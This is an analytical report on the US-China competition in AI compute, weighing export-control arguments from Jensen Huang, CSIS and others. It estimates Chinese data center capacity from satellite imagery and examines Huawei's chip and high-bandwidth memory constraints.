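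The second effect is small. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China 10%, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. If China gained 5 points from new production, with no loss to the United States, the ratio would fall to 4.8 to 1. If the same 5 points came out of the American share, it would fall to 4.5 to 1. Most of the change comes from China's gain, because China starts with so little. The argument also assumes that the shortage continues and that chips for China use factory capacity Nvidia could use for other customers.

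In another CSIS paper, *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas addresses the objection that Chinese companies have built good models despite the restrictions. He thinks a country's total compute matters less than whether it can gather enough in one place for at least one laboratory to keep up. He expected China to manage this for a while with Chinese chips, smuggled chips and the slower chips Nvidia made for China. But if training a leading model takes millions of chips by 2030, he argues, these sources will no longer be enough. On this view, a good Chinese model in 2025 is not evidence that the restrictions have failed. The argument is therefore hard to test early, but it implies that the gap between the two countries' models should eventually widen.

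The gap will decide the race only if a lead of some months matters a great deal. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued to Huang in April 2026 that it does, citing Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find security flaws in widely used software. Because Anthropic had such a model first, it could let American companies repair their systems before it released the model more widely. Compute also limits how many copies of a model can run at once, and Patel argued that a million automated hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand.

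Some supporters expect a more decisive result. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said in December 2026 that "there will be a winner" in the race to control machine intelligence (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Patel's example shows only that a head start gives defenders time. CSIS is more cautious than Scott and expects well-run controls to give the United States "a meaningful, though far from permanent, edge". David Feith of the Hudson Institute says the advantage will last only if the United States and its allies protect it.

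### Restrictions that help Huawei

Huang is the most prominent critic of the restrictions, and Nvidia, his company, would gain a great deal if the government lifted them. It had $17 billion in revenue from Chinese customers in the year to January 2025. At the Senate hearing, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of increasing Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk. According to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, he testified that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, but accepted that people were smuggling computers with its chips into China. His financial interest is a good reason to check his facts, but it doesn't make his argument wrong. He also doesn't ask for unlimited trade. Fortune (2025) quotes him in December 2025 as supporting export controls that give American companies "the best and the most and first".

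Huang first argues that China already has enough compute to do what Washington fears. He told Patel that Chinese 7-nanometer chips were roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and that companies had trained most of the models then in use on Hopper chips. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, but China has plenty of electricity and can connect more chips. Huang therefore thinks the restrictions can't keep China from building powerful AI and can only affect whose technology it uses.

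This matters to Huang because programmers write AI software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools and libraries that Nvidia has developed over many years. A company that switches to another maker's chips has to rewrite or adapt much of that software. Huang says that half of the world's AI developers are in China. While they use CUDA, their improvements and the open models they release work best on American chips. If they move to Huawei's chips, customers in the Middle East or Africa may find that the best free models run better on Chinese hardware. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

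Huang also cites Huawei as a precedent. In *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), an interview at the think tank CSIS, he said that people had expected policy to isolate Huawei inside China when it was building 5G mobile networks. Instead, Huawei had a billion phone users at home to itself, which let it grow large enough to export to countries in China's Belt and Road program of foreign investment. Huang expects the same with AI chips. He said the Chinese semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20 to 30%. At those rates, an industry a tenth of the size would catch up in about five years. McGuire, by contrast, forecasts that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia in AI chips.

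Nvidia has lost the Chinese market. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported Huang's statement that the company's share there had fallen from 95% to zero. By May 2026, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026), he was saying that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, and he blamed the American restrictions. Huang argues that the loss weakens the United States as well as Nvidia, because foreign sales pay for research and a strong technology industry helps pay for the military.

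Advocates of Chinese self-reliance agree with part of this. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was less worried than before about China's lack of advanced chips, according to CSIS. Ren said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor industry by 2028. Huawei benefits from state support for this goal, so Ren has a commercial interest too. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that the restrictions "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation because companies with fewer chips had to use them more efficiently.

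Foreign makers of chip factory equipment have made a similar case. *Silent Saboteurs*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), describes why the Netherlands and Japan were unwilling to stop their companies from servicing machines already in China. The companies said that if they stopped, Chinese engineers trained on the machines would quickly take over the work, and the foreign firms would lose the business and their knowledge of what the Chinese factories were doing.

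Patel pressed Huang on an apparent contradiction. Huang says Nvidia would win in China because its chips are better, but also that China will do the same things without them. Huang replied that people take what they can get when nothing better is available. The two claims are consistent if Huawei can make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, even if Huawei's are worse. If Huawei can't, selling Nvidia chips adds to what China can do, and supporters of the restrictions are right on that point.

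Patel also doubted that selling chips creates lasting dependence. Tesla and Apple sold excellent cars and phones in China, but Chinese companies still came to dominate both markets there. American AI companies already use several kinds of chips, and Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's. Huang answered that moving a model takes a lot of work and that computing platforms are much harder to replace than cars. Evidence in the CSIS paper suggests that he is right about the difficulty, but that it is temporary. Google invested heavily in moving its AI software from Nvidia's chips to its own and still took two to three years to get major benefits. DeepSeek tested Huawei's chips and software and concluded that they were years from being a workable alternative. Sales to China might therefore delay a Chinese software platform by some years, while giving Chinese companies more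 compute during that time.

The restrictions also probably did not create China's wish for independence. CSIS describes a Chinese government order, the 3-5-2 policy, that required agencies and many state companies to remove all foreign technology within three years. In 2020 Huawei was preparing to profit from this with a 7-nanometer AI chip that TSMC would make. American restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Nvidia benefited instead. Beijing had chosen self-reliance before Washington restricted AI chips, so Huang can claim at most that the later rules sped up the effort and gave private companies a reason to join it. Goujon and colleagues think American officials had already accepted this as a drawback of their policy.

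The argument about research funding looks weakest, because Nvidia was not short of money for research. Its revenue rose 85% to $81.62 billion in the quarter when Huang said he had largely conceded China, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia says it has ‘largely conceded’ China’s AI chip market to Huawei*. If other customers bought the chips that China could not, the restrictions may have cost Nvidia little in the short term. Huang's concern about losing developers doesn't depend on Nvidia's revenue, because a software platform can lose users in one market while sales grow elsewhere.

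### Better measures than the largest machine

The remaining critics accept that the United States has more compute and question how much this shows. Huang told CSIS in December 2025 that AI was a "five-layer cake" and compared the two countries on each layer:

| Layer | Huang's comparison |
|---|---|
| Energy | China has twice as much as the United States |
| Chips | The United States is generations ahead |
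| Infrastructure | China builds much faster; an American AI supercomputer takes about three years |
| Models | The best American models are about six months ahead, but China is well ahead in open ones |
| Applications | The Chinese public is much more optimistic about AI |

These are quick judgments from an interview, and Huang cited no survey for the last one. But McGuire agrees with much of the comparison, since he also thinks China is at least level with the United States in everything except hardware. He concludes that hardware will decide the race because the two countries are otherwise close, while Huang concludes that a country can lead in chips and still lose.

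DeepSeek provided the main evidence that efficiency can make up for limited hardware. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. A cluster of 10,000 such chips could do that in under 12 days. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced its o1 model, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model built on V3. Goujon and colleagues found that DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. An independent cloud company offered R1 for only slightly more than DeepSeek did, so the low price was not just a subsidy.

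The $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of all the experiments before the final run. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 Hopper chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. CSIS also points out that efficiency helps everyone, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies could apply them to far more chips. Both American and Chinese companies were working on efficiency before the restrictions, a point the paper also makes in response to Zhang.

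Open models strengthen the argument about measurement. When a company releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable chips can run it, so the company doesn't need a large data center to reach users around the world. DeepSeek's own service had repeated outages in early 2025 because it had too little compute for its new users. Goujon and colleagues report that the problem eased within weeks, partly because American cloud providers began to host DeepSeek's models. A count of chips in China would not include the American compute that helped these models spread.

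If rivals can copy most of a model's abilities soon after its release, the owner of the largest cluster also ends up paying for progress that others share. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. CSIS compares the possible result to the drug industry, where a new drug costs billions of dollars to develop and very little to copy. Drug companies have patents, but AI companies have much weaker protection, especially against competitors in China.

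Some people think the most important measure is how widely a country uses AI. In Huang's account to the think tank audience, Britain invented electricity, but the United States applied it faster and more broadly and gained more from it. Chinese official strategy has long emphasized use as well as invention. Under the government's 2017 AI plan, China should reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications by 2025, and AI should become the main force behind industrial upgrading. John Hamre, who interviewed Huang, noted that half of the two million robots installed worldwide in the previous year were in China. A factory robot can run a small model, so a country could gain a great deal from AI in manufacturing without the best model or the largest supercomputer.

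Rhodium's study applies several of these doubts to American policy. Goujon and colleagues identified five assumptions behind it:

- American restrictions will hold back Chinese chip production.
- Chinese AI companies will compete mainly at home.
- Other countries will accept dependence on American technology and the conditions that come with it.
- American companies can protect their investments in the leading models.
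- Demand for electricity will grow exponentially along with demand for AI.

They thought continued foreign servicing of Chinese factories weakened the first assumption. The rapid spread of DeepSeek's models had already weakened the second, although the data centers Huawei had built abroad did not yet contain AI hardware. As for the fourth, OpenAI's lead with o1 had lasted only months, and the company lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. The study dates from February 2025, and some of it is now out of date. For example, the third assumption was central to the diffusion rule, which the Trump administration has mostly repealed.

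Although Goujon and colleagues criticize the policy's assumptions, they write that DeepSeek's advances "do not invalidate the case for large-scale AI compute", because companies will use efficiency gains to build more powerful models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues only that controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. A supporter of the restrictions could accept that and still want to slow China down.

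Chinese experts are similarly careful. Li Guojie, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, called saving computing power China's "basic choice" after DeepSeek's success. In the same interview, which CSIS quotes, he said that compute was still necessary and that inference, or running models for users, would become the largest need. This is a difficulty for anyone who puts adoption first, because if hundreds of millions of people and companies use AI every day, they need a great deal of compute, even though it doesn't have to be in one place.

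The Chinese government is also still pursuing scale. CSIS's paper on the compute race describes a national network, started in 2022, meant to pool computing power across China much as an electrical grid pools electricity. Harithas expects China to also look for ways around American strengths, such as algorithms that need much less compute. He notes that China came to lead in electric cars without first mastering gasoline engines. He presents this strategy as one a Chinese planner might reasonably try, but accepts that China could bet on the wrong technology.

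### Six questions of fact

The three positions differ partly in values, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of trade. But each also depends on claims that evidence can support or weaken. They come apart on six questions:

1. Are large Chinese systems being missed? All sides usually assume that China has no site near the top of the ranking. A large hidden system would weaken the claim that denied chips have held China back.
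2. Can China make enough AI chips of its own? McGuire thinks Huawei will produce only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia, while Huang thinks China already has plenty. Huang's argument that sales to China add little to its abilities depends on this more than on anything else.
3. How much American computing power does China still get? Legal sales, smuggling and rented chips all reduce the effect of the restrictions. If they supply most of what Chinese companies need, a lack of chips can't explain much of the gap.
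4. Do money, electricity or Beijing's choices hold China back? McGuire attributes low Chinese spending to the chip shortage. If Chinese companies would spend little anyway, or if Beijing turns away chips that they could legally buy, lifting the restrictions would change less than either he or Huang expects.
5. How far does more computing power produce better AI? Supporters of the restrictions need a large and lasting effect. Those who prefer other measures need efficiency, copying or wide use to make up for most of the difference.
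6. Does withholding compute make the rivalry safer? Patel's case for a head start assumes that the leader uses the time well. Huang thinks dialogue with China is the way to prevent misuse, and that the United States will be more secure if China keeps using American technology.

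## Are large Chinese systems being missed?

A list of known sites could miss a large Chinese system that is kept secret. Chinese AI companies have reasons to be secretive, since several are on American lists of restricted buyers and a site full of smuggled Nvidia chips would attract investigators. China has also kept very large computers off a public ranking before.

### The precedent of the Top500

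China first led the Top500 list of scientific supercomputers in 2010. According to The Express Tribune (2026), it stopped submitting systems in 2023, after years of American export controls. Some of its best machines were missing even earlier. Chik reported in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that the list's co-founder, Jack Dongarra, complained that China's newest systems were absent while it still had more systems on the list than any other country.

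In June 2026 LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, entered the Top500 list in first place. Top500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, on the standard 64-bit test. LineShine kept first place in November, when China had 18 systems on the list and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China's withdrawal from the list is therefore no longer complete, but most of the country's large machines are probably still missing.

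LineShine shows that China can build a world-leading computer without telling the compilers of the Top500 list. But it is little evidence about AI systems, because it uses only general-purpose processors. Even at 64-bit arithmetic, which it was built for, its theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflops equals only about 41,000 H100s, each capable of about 67 trillion operations per second. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told reporters that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies submitted their systems. The Top500 also relies on owners to submit their systems, while the compilers of AI databases search for systems themselves.

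### How far the databases reach

Epoch AI's older database of more than 500 chip clusters covered 10 to 20% of world capacity in 2025. Each entry has a rating for how likely the cluster is to exist roughly as reported. The public version left out the names of Chinese systems and rounded their figures, so outsiders could not check them individually. The newer database of AI data centers names Chinese sites, maps them and shows the satellite images.

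Epoch estimates the newer database's coverage by dividing the compute at the sites it lists by the compute of all AI chips sold. At the end of March 2026, this was 5.2 million H100e out of 20.2 million, or 26% (*Largest AI Data Center*). In July, the database had about 60 sites, three of them Chinese, and covered 27% (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). By September 16, it had 86 sites and covered 44%, and Epoch now estimates 46%. This expansion shows how much the database was missing in the summer, but it added no Chinese site anywhere near the top.

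The database covers a much smaller share of AI compute in China than it does on average. If China had about 10% of the world's AI compute in March, it had roughly 2 million H100e. Four of the Chinese sites in the database, Ulanqab, Horinger, Wuhu and Zhangbei, have 289,000 between them, or about 14% of that, so most of China's AI chips must be somewhere else.

Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, and sometimes by accident. While looking for Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, its analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. The analysts search satellite images for the cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Chinese substations are often inside a plain rectangular building, but the cables still have to come out of it. Construction permits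 are among the best sources on American sites but are harder to get in many other countries. Epoch partly compensates by including smaller sites outside the United States.

These methods are more likely to miss many small sites than one enormous one. Epoch says data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. It also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and it can't apply its cooling model to some Amazon buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one of several verification methods.

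### Horinger from above

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the IT power of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have very few cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so a building with little cooling is unlikely to contain many. Cottier and Bye therefore excluded the North zone, leaving four finished buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. They estimated that these buildings have a total IT power of 286 MW, based on the type, size and number of the cooling units.

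Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, some fans have colored "ghosts", which appear when a satellite records different colors a moment apart and the blades move in between. Epoch also noted cars parked outside one building. Three buildings show signs of operation, and the fourth was complete in September but had not yet started operating.

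| Building | Zone | Start of operation | Compute on the campus by then (H100e) | IT power by then (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (expected) | 104,000 | 216 |
| 6 | South | Early 2028 (expected) | 141,000 | 351 |

The first four buildings add up to 216 MW in the table, not 286, because Epoch assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use. The 76% figure is the reported occupancy for the whole Horinger New Area, the district around the campus.

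No satellite can see which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling about four months earlier. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B in the three running buildings, or one chip for every 1.5 kilowatts of IT power. Huawei's own figures imply that a 910C does 0.76 times as much arithmetic as an H100:

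105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100e

The 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

The interval is wide because several steps in the estimate could be wrong. Manufacturers' specifications would allow the cooling estimate to be off by a factor of two in either direction, although where Epoch could check its estimates against another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The occupancy rate may not fit this campus, and if every rack were in use, the three buildings would have about 107,000 H100e. The estimate could also be too high, because spinning fans show only that a building is on, and some of the well-cooled space may hold ordinary servers. Huawei's documents mention "hypernode" servers, which it designed mainly for training and running large models, but the campus probably has other customers too.

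The guess about chips may be the least reliable part of these estimates, as the November cut to the Wuhu figure showed. But even the top of the estimated range for Horinger is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's compute. The uncertainty could change Horinger's rank within China, though it makes little difference to the gap with the United States.

### Other candidates in China

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and examined several of the largest candidates closely. They concluded that only the VNET campus at Ulanqab and Huawei's site at Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Wuhu now looks smaller than Horinger because its estimate has been revised to 53,000 H100e, but the estimates are uncertain enough that this order could be wrong.

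Ulanqab has a higher estimate, at 123,000 H100e, but the evidence for it is less direct. Epoch AI assumes that each building there started up three months after it was finished, and infers which chips it holds from what was available at the time. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the campus would have about 261,000 H100e, roughly twice the current estimate but only 18% of Colossus 2's capacity.

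News reports often give the number of chips but not their speed. Alibaba's Zhangbei site has about 213,000 Nvidia H20s, according to a copy of Epoch's data published by Globaia. That is almost twice as many chips as Horinger has, but they provide less than half as much compute. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If they were all 910Cs, they would come to 38,000 H100e. In 2025, Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centers, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips (Tom's Hardware, *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*). Together, they would have had slightly less compute than Ulanqab. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia, with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips according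 to TechNode (2026), would add about 80,000 H100e at the rate Epoch uses for Horinger's next building.

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Z.AI, a Chinese AI company formerly called Zhipu, had finished a 1 GW data center with only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, the report relied on one unnamed person, who did not give the location, cost or construction schedule. A second report, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026), also cited unnamed people, and the company did not immediately respond to questions.

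If 1 GW is the power available to the computers, a full site would need about 670,000 chips at Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts each. Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in all of 2025. The servers and network for 1 GW would cost $26 billion under Epoch's cost model, while Z.AI was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. Z.AI therefore seems much more likely to have a very large building, or the use of one, than to have filled it with chips. Bloomberg's source also said that the company had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Five clusters of 10,000 910Cs would together have 38,000 H100e, less than half of Horinger's total.

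If full, Z.AI's site would have about half a million H100e. That would make it by far the largest in China and a third the size of Colossus 2, but still too small for the American top five. The site is therefore the best reason to doubt that Ulanqab is China's largest, though it gives little reason to think that China has a hidden rival to the leaders.

### National totals and linked cities

Official Chinese figures can make the country's known sites look tiny. At a conference in 2025, the organizers gave China's total AI compute as 788 exaflops in June of that year, according to Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*. This seems to be about 360 times as much as LineShine, but the total counts 16-bit operations and LineShine's score counts 64-bit ones. An H100 does about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, so the official total converts to:

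(788 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 796,000 H100e

All of China would then have had about half as much compute as Colossus 2 has now. The research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of 2025, or about 1.05 million H100e. Epoch's estimates imply a higher total of about 1.5 million, which is 10% of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered worldwide by November 2025. The official totals therefore don't suggest that foreign analysts have overlooked a reserve of compute.

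It is also hard to tell what such totals include. In May 2025, Strider (2025) identified more than 750 exaflops of projected capacity in China, seven times the government's goal of 105 exaflops for that year. Its count of more than 250 AI data centers came from a Chinese institute with government ties and included both completed and announced centers.

The best case that outsiders underestimate China comes from SemiAnalysis. Its report *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data center facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 GW, and reports that published estimates of the total differ by a factor of 15. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of this capacity, or almost 5 GW, and rents nearly all of it. The company is private and doesn't have to publish accounts, and many of its landlords have never listed on a stock exchange.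 If ByteDance uses the Ulanqab campus, it would be less than 5% of the company's data center space.

But the 24 GW covers data centers of every kind, including those for websites and office software, and many are partly empty. At Ulanqab's efficiency, 24 GW of AI chips would be more than 13 million H100e, over six times what China is thought to have. China clearly has more room for AI servers than outsiders have mapped, but Everlyn and colleagues themselves describe its chip supply as constrained.

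China's largest system may instead be spread across multiple sites. In December 2025, China opened a research network that links 40 cities over about 2,000 kilometers. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post, repeats a claim that the network is 98% as efficient as a single data center. Tom's Hardware describes a separate plan to join existing data centers using Huawei's networking technology.

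A network doesn't add chips to the national total, though it could make scattered chips more useful. But a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through optical fiber, and chips training one model may need to exchange results many times in that time. The 98% figure is more plausible for moving large files, or for jobs that rarely communicate, than for training a leading model as if all the chips were in one place.

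### Could a rival to Colossus 2 stay hidden?

A secret site would need chips, and there is an estimate of how many Huawei has sold. By the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye, it had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs. Suppose that every one of them was in the same place, and that the older 910B was as fast as the 910C, which it isn't:

1,507,000 × 0.76 ≈ 1,145,000 H100e

Colossus 2 has 1,475,000 H100e. Chips sold after March could also be running by now, but only if they were sold by early August, assuming the same four-month delay. Four more months of sales at Huawei's average 2025 pace would add about 206,000 H100e, still not enough to match Colossus 2. Even fifth place in the world, at 769,000 H100e, would take just over a million 910Cs. That is more than Huawei had sold by March, and Horinger and Ulanqab alone seem to have taken almost 30% of the 910Cs sold by then.

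A large system built from imported chips is harder to rule out. To rival Colossus 2, it would need some 590,000 of Nvidia's B200s, at about 2.5 H100e each, or almost 10 million H20s. Whatever the mix of chips, a site that size would hold almost three-quarters of the 2 million H100e that China had in March, at a time when the country's best-known AI companies were short of compute. In July, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, stopped taking new subscribers so that it could serve its existing ones.

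Electricity use provides a separate check for hidden systems. At the efficiency of the Ulanqab system, matching Colossus 2 would take about 2.6 GW of IT power. Running at the usual 60 to 80% of capacity, the computers would draw 1.6 to 2.1 GW before cooling. Data services in the whole city of Ulanqab, one of China's main data center hubs, consumed 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), an average of about 0.9 GW. The city had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025. A hidden rival using Huawei chips would therefore need about twice as much electricity as all the city's data services, as well as large power lines and cooling towers. Newer Nvidia chips would roughly halve the power needed, but a site drawing more than a gigawatt would still be very hard to conceal from satellites.

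A smaller secret site is possible. One with 250,000 H100e, twice the estimate for Ulanqab, would need about 330,000 910Cs, or a little over a third of those sold by March. It could be in a region that Epoch hasn't searched, or in buildings that look like ordinary data centers. It would change the ranking within China but have only a sixth of the compute of Colossus 2.

The supply argument depends on Epoch's sales figures, which are estimates. But a hidden site using only 910Cs would need 1.94 million of them to match Colossus 2, more than twice as many as Epoch thinks Huawei had sold in total by March.

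## Can China make enough AI chips of its own?

China probably can't make enough AI chips of its own before 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, the share is only 6%. If all of Huawei's 2026 chips were in one building, they would have about 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

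Other Chinese companies make AI chips, but Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of domestic AI compute production. The national total would then be about 1.1 million H100e, or almost 5% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei designs the Ascend chips and relies on other Chinese companies for most of the parts. SMIC makes the logic dies. CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer, is only starting to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities. Difficulties at SMIC mainly make each chip slower and more expensive, while those at CXMT limit how many chips Huawei can finish.

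### Printing transistors on older machines

Chip factories print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer, a process called lithography. The densest chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses older machines that use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and can't print the finest patterns in one pass.

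SMIC gets around this with multipatterning. It splits a dense layer of the circuit into several sparser patterns and prints them one after another, so the lines of one pass fall between the lines of the previous one. Each extra pass takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones, so the factory finishes fewer wafers, at a higher cost and with more faults.

The resulting chips are also less dense. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, because both companies will improve and China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after that.

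A designer can make up for low density with a larger die, but large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, the yield (the share of dies that work) falls exponentially with area. Epoch gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, the yield of an 800-square-millimeter die would be:

0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12, or 12%

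This probably explains why Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has smaller dies than its predecessor. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the 950 has two of about 400. By the same formula, the smaller die would have a yield of 35% instead of 18%. More of them also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get about 3.3 times as many working dies from each wafer. These yields are only illustrations, but reports that Epoch AI cited in July 2025 put SMIC's real 7-nanometer yield below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Large dies were less of a problem for the 910C because many of them reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. The smaller dies limit the chip's speed, and a 950 does only about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100.

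But poor yields don't explain why Huawei makes so few chips. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. If SMIC had given all its advanced capacity to Ascend dies, it could have made enough for tens of millions of chips a year. Huawei was also building its own factories, and according to some reports, their combined production could exceed SMIC's in 2026.

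### The memory shortage

HBM is difficult to make because it is a stack of ordinary memory dies. The manufacturer has to thin the wafers, etch tiny vertical channels through them, fill these with metal and bond eight or more layers. CXMT has been making ordinary memory for years, but at the end of 2025 it put only about 5,000 wafers a month into HBM. SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so much of that increase will come too late for Huawei's 2026 production.

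SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. It calculated that Huawei could have made more than five million of these chips with unlimited memory. Chinese officials apparently agree that memory is the bottleneck. In trade talks in 2025, they asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

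Epoch estimates that Nvidia gets 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, mostly from South Korea, and has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese factories.

Huawei has been filling the gap with foreign memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before the American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung sold them seven million of those in the single month between the announcement and the deadline. Epoch estimates what was left of the stockpile at the start of 2026, assuming that Huawei received 80% of it and that each stack held 16 gigabytes:

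Bought: 13 million × 0.8 × 16 GB ≈ 166 million GB

Used in late 2024 and 2025: about 122 million GB

Left: about 45 million GB

Each 910C needs 128 GB of memory, and about a fifth of the memory is lost in packaging, so the remaining memory would be enough for 280,000 chips. Epoch adds 150,000 chips to that figure because Huawei used smuggled memory in some of its 2025 chips, which left more of the stockpile unused. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the remaining stockpile in 2026.

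The smuggling estimate is much less certain. Epoch derives it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, converted into gigabytes at an assumed price. SemiAnalysis reported that these distributors had supplied China with nonworking chips that contained HBM, and thought this trade had stopped by September 2025. Other routes seem to have opened since. In November 2026, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) described a report that Huawei had told some customers to find their own HBM for its chips, and that smugglers were bringing memory into China through Hong Kong and inside decoy processors.

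Rising prices also point to a shortage. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for an Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM. That was 20 to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters. Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%.

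The price increase removes one of Huawei's few advantages. Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, against $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which made the two chips equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. At the new price, the 950DT offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300. The B300's lead in arithmetic per dollar grows from 3.4 times to more than six times.

### Two chips from one design

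Huawei has adapted its chips to the memory it can get. A language model answers a request in two stages. The first, called prefill, processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it reads. The second, called decode, writes the answer one word fragment at a time and rereads large parts of the model from memory for each fragment. A chip with slow memory can therefore do prefill reasonably well but is poor at decode.

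The Ascend 950PR, designed for prefill, uses the same logic dies as the 950DT, designed for decode. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the older 910C. Epoch thinks this memory is similar to LPDDR, a cheaper type common in phones, which CXMT already makes in large amounts. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

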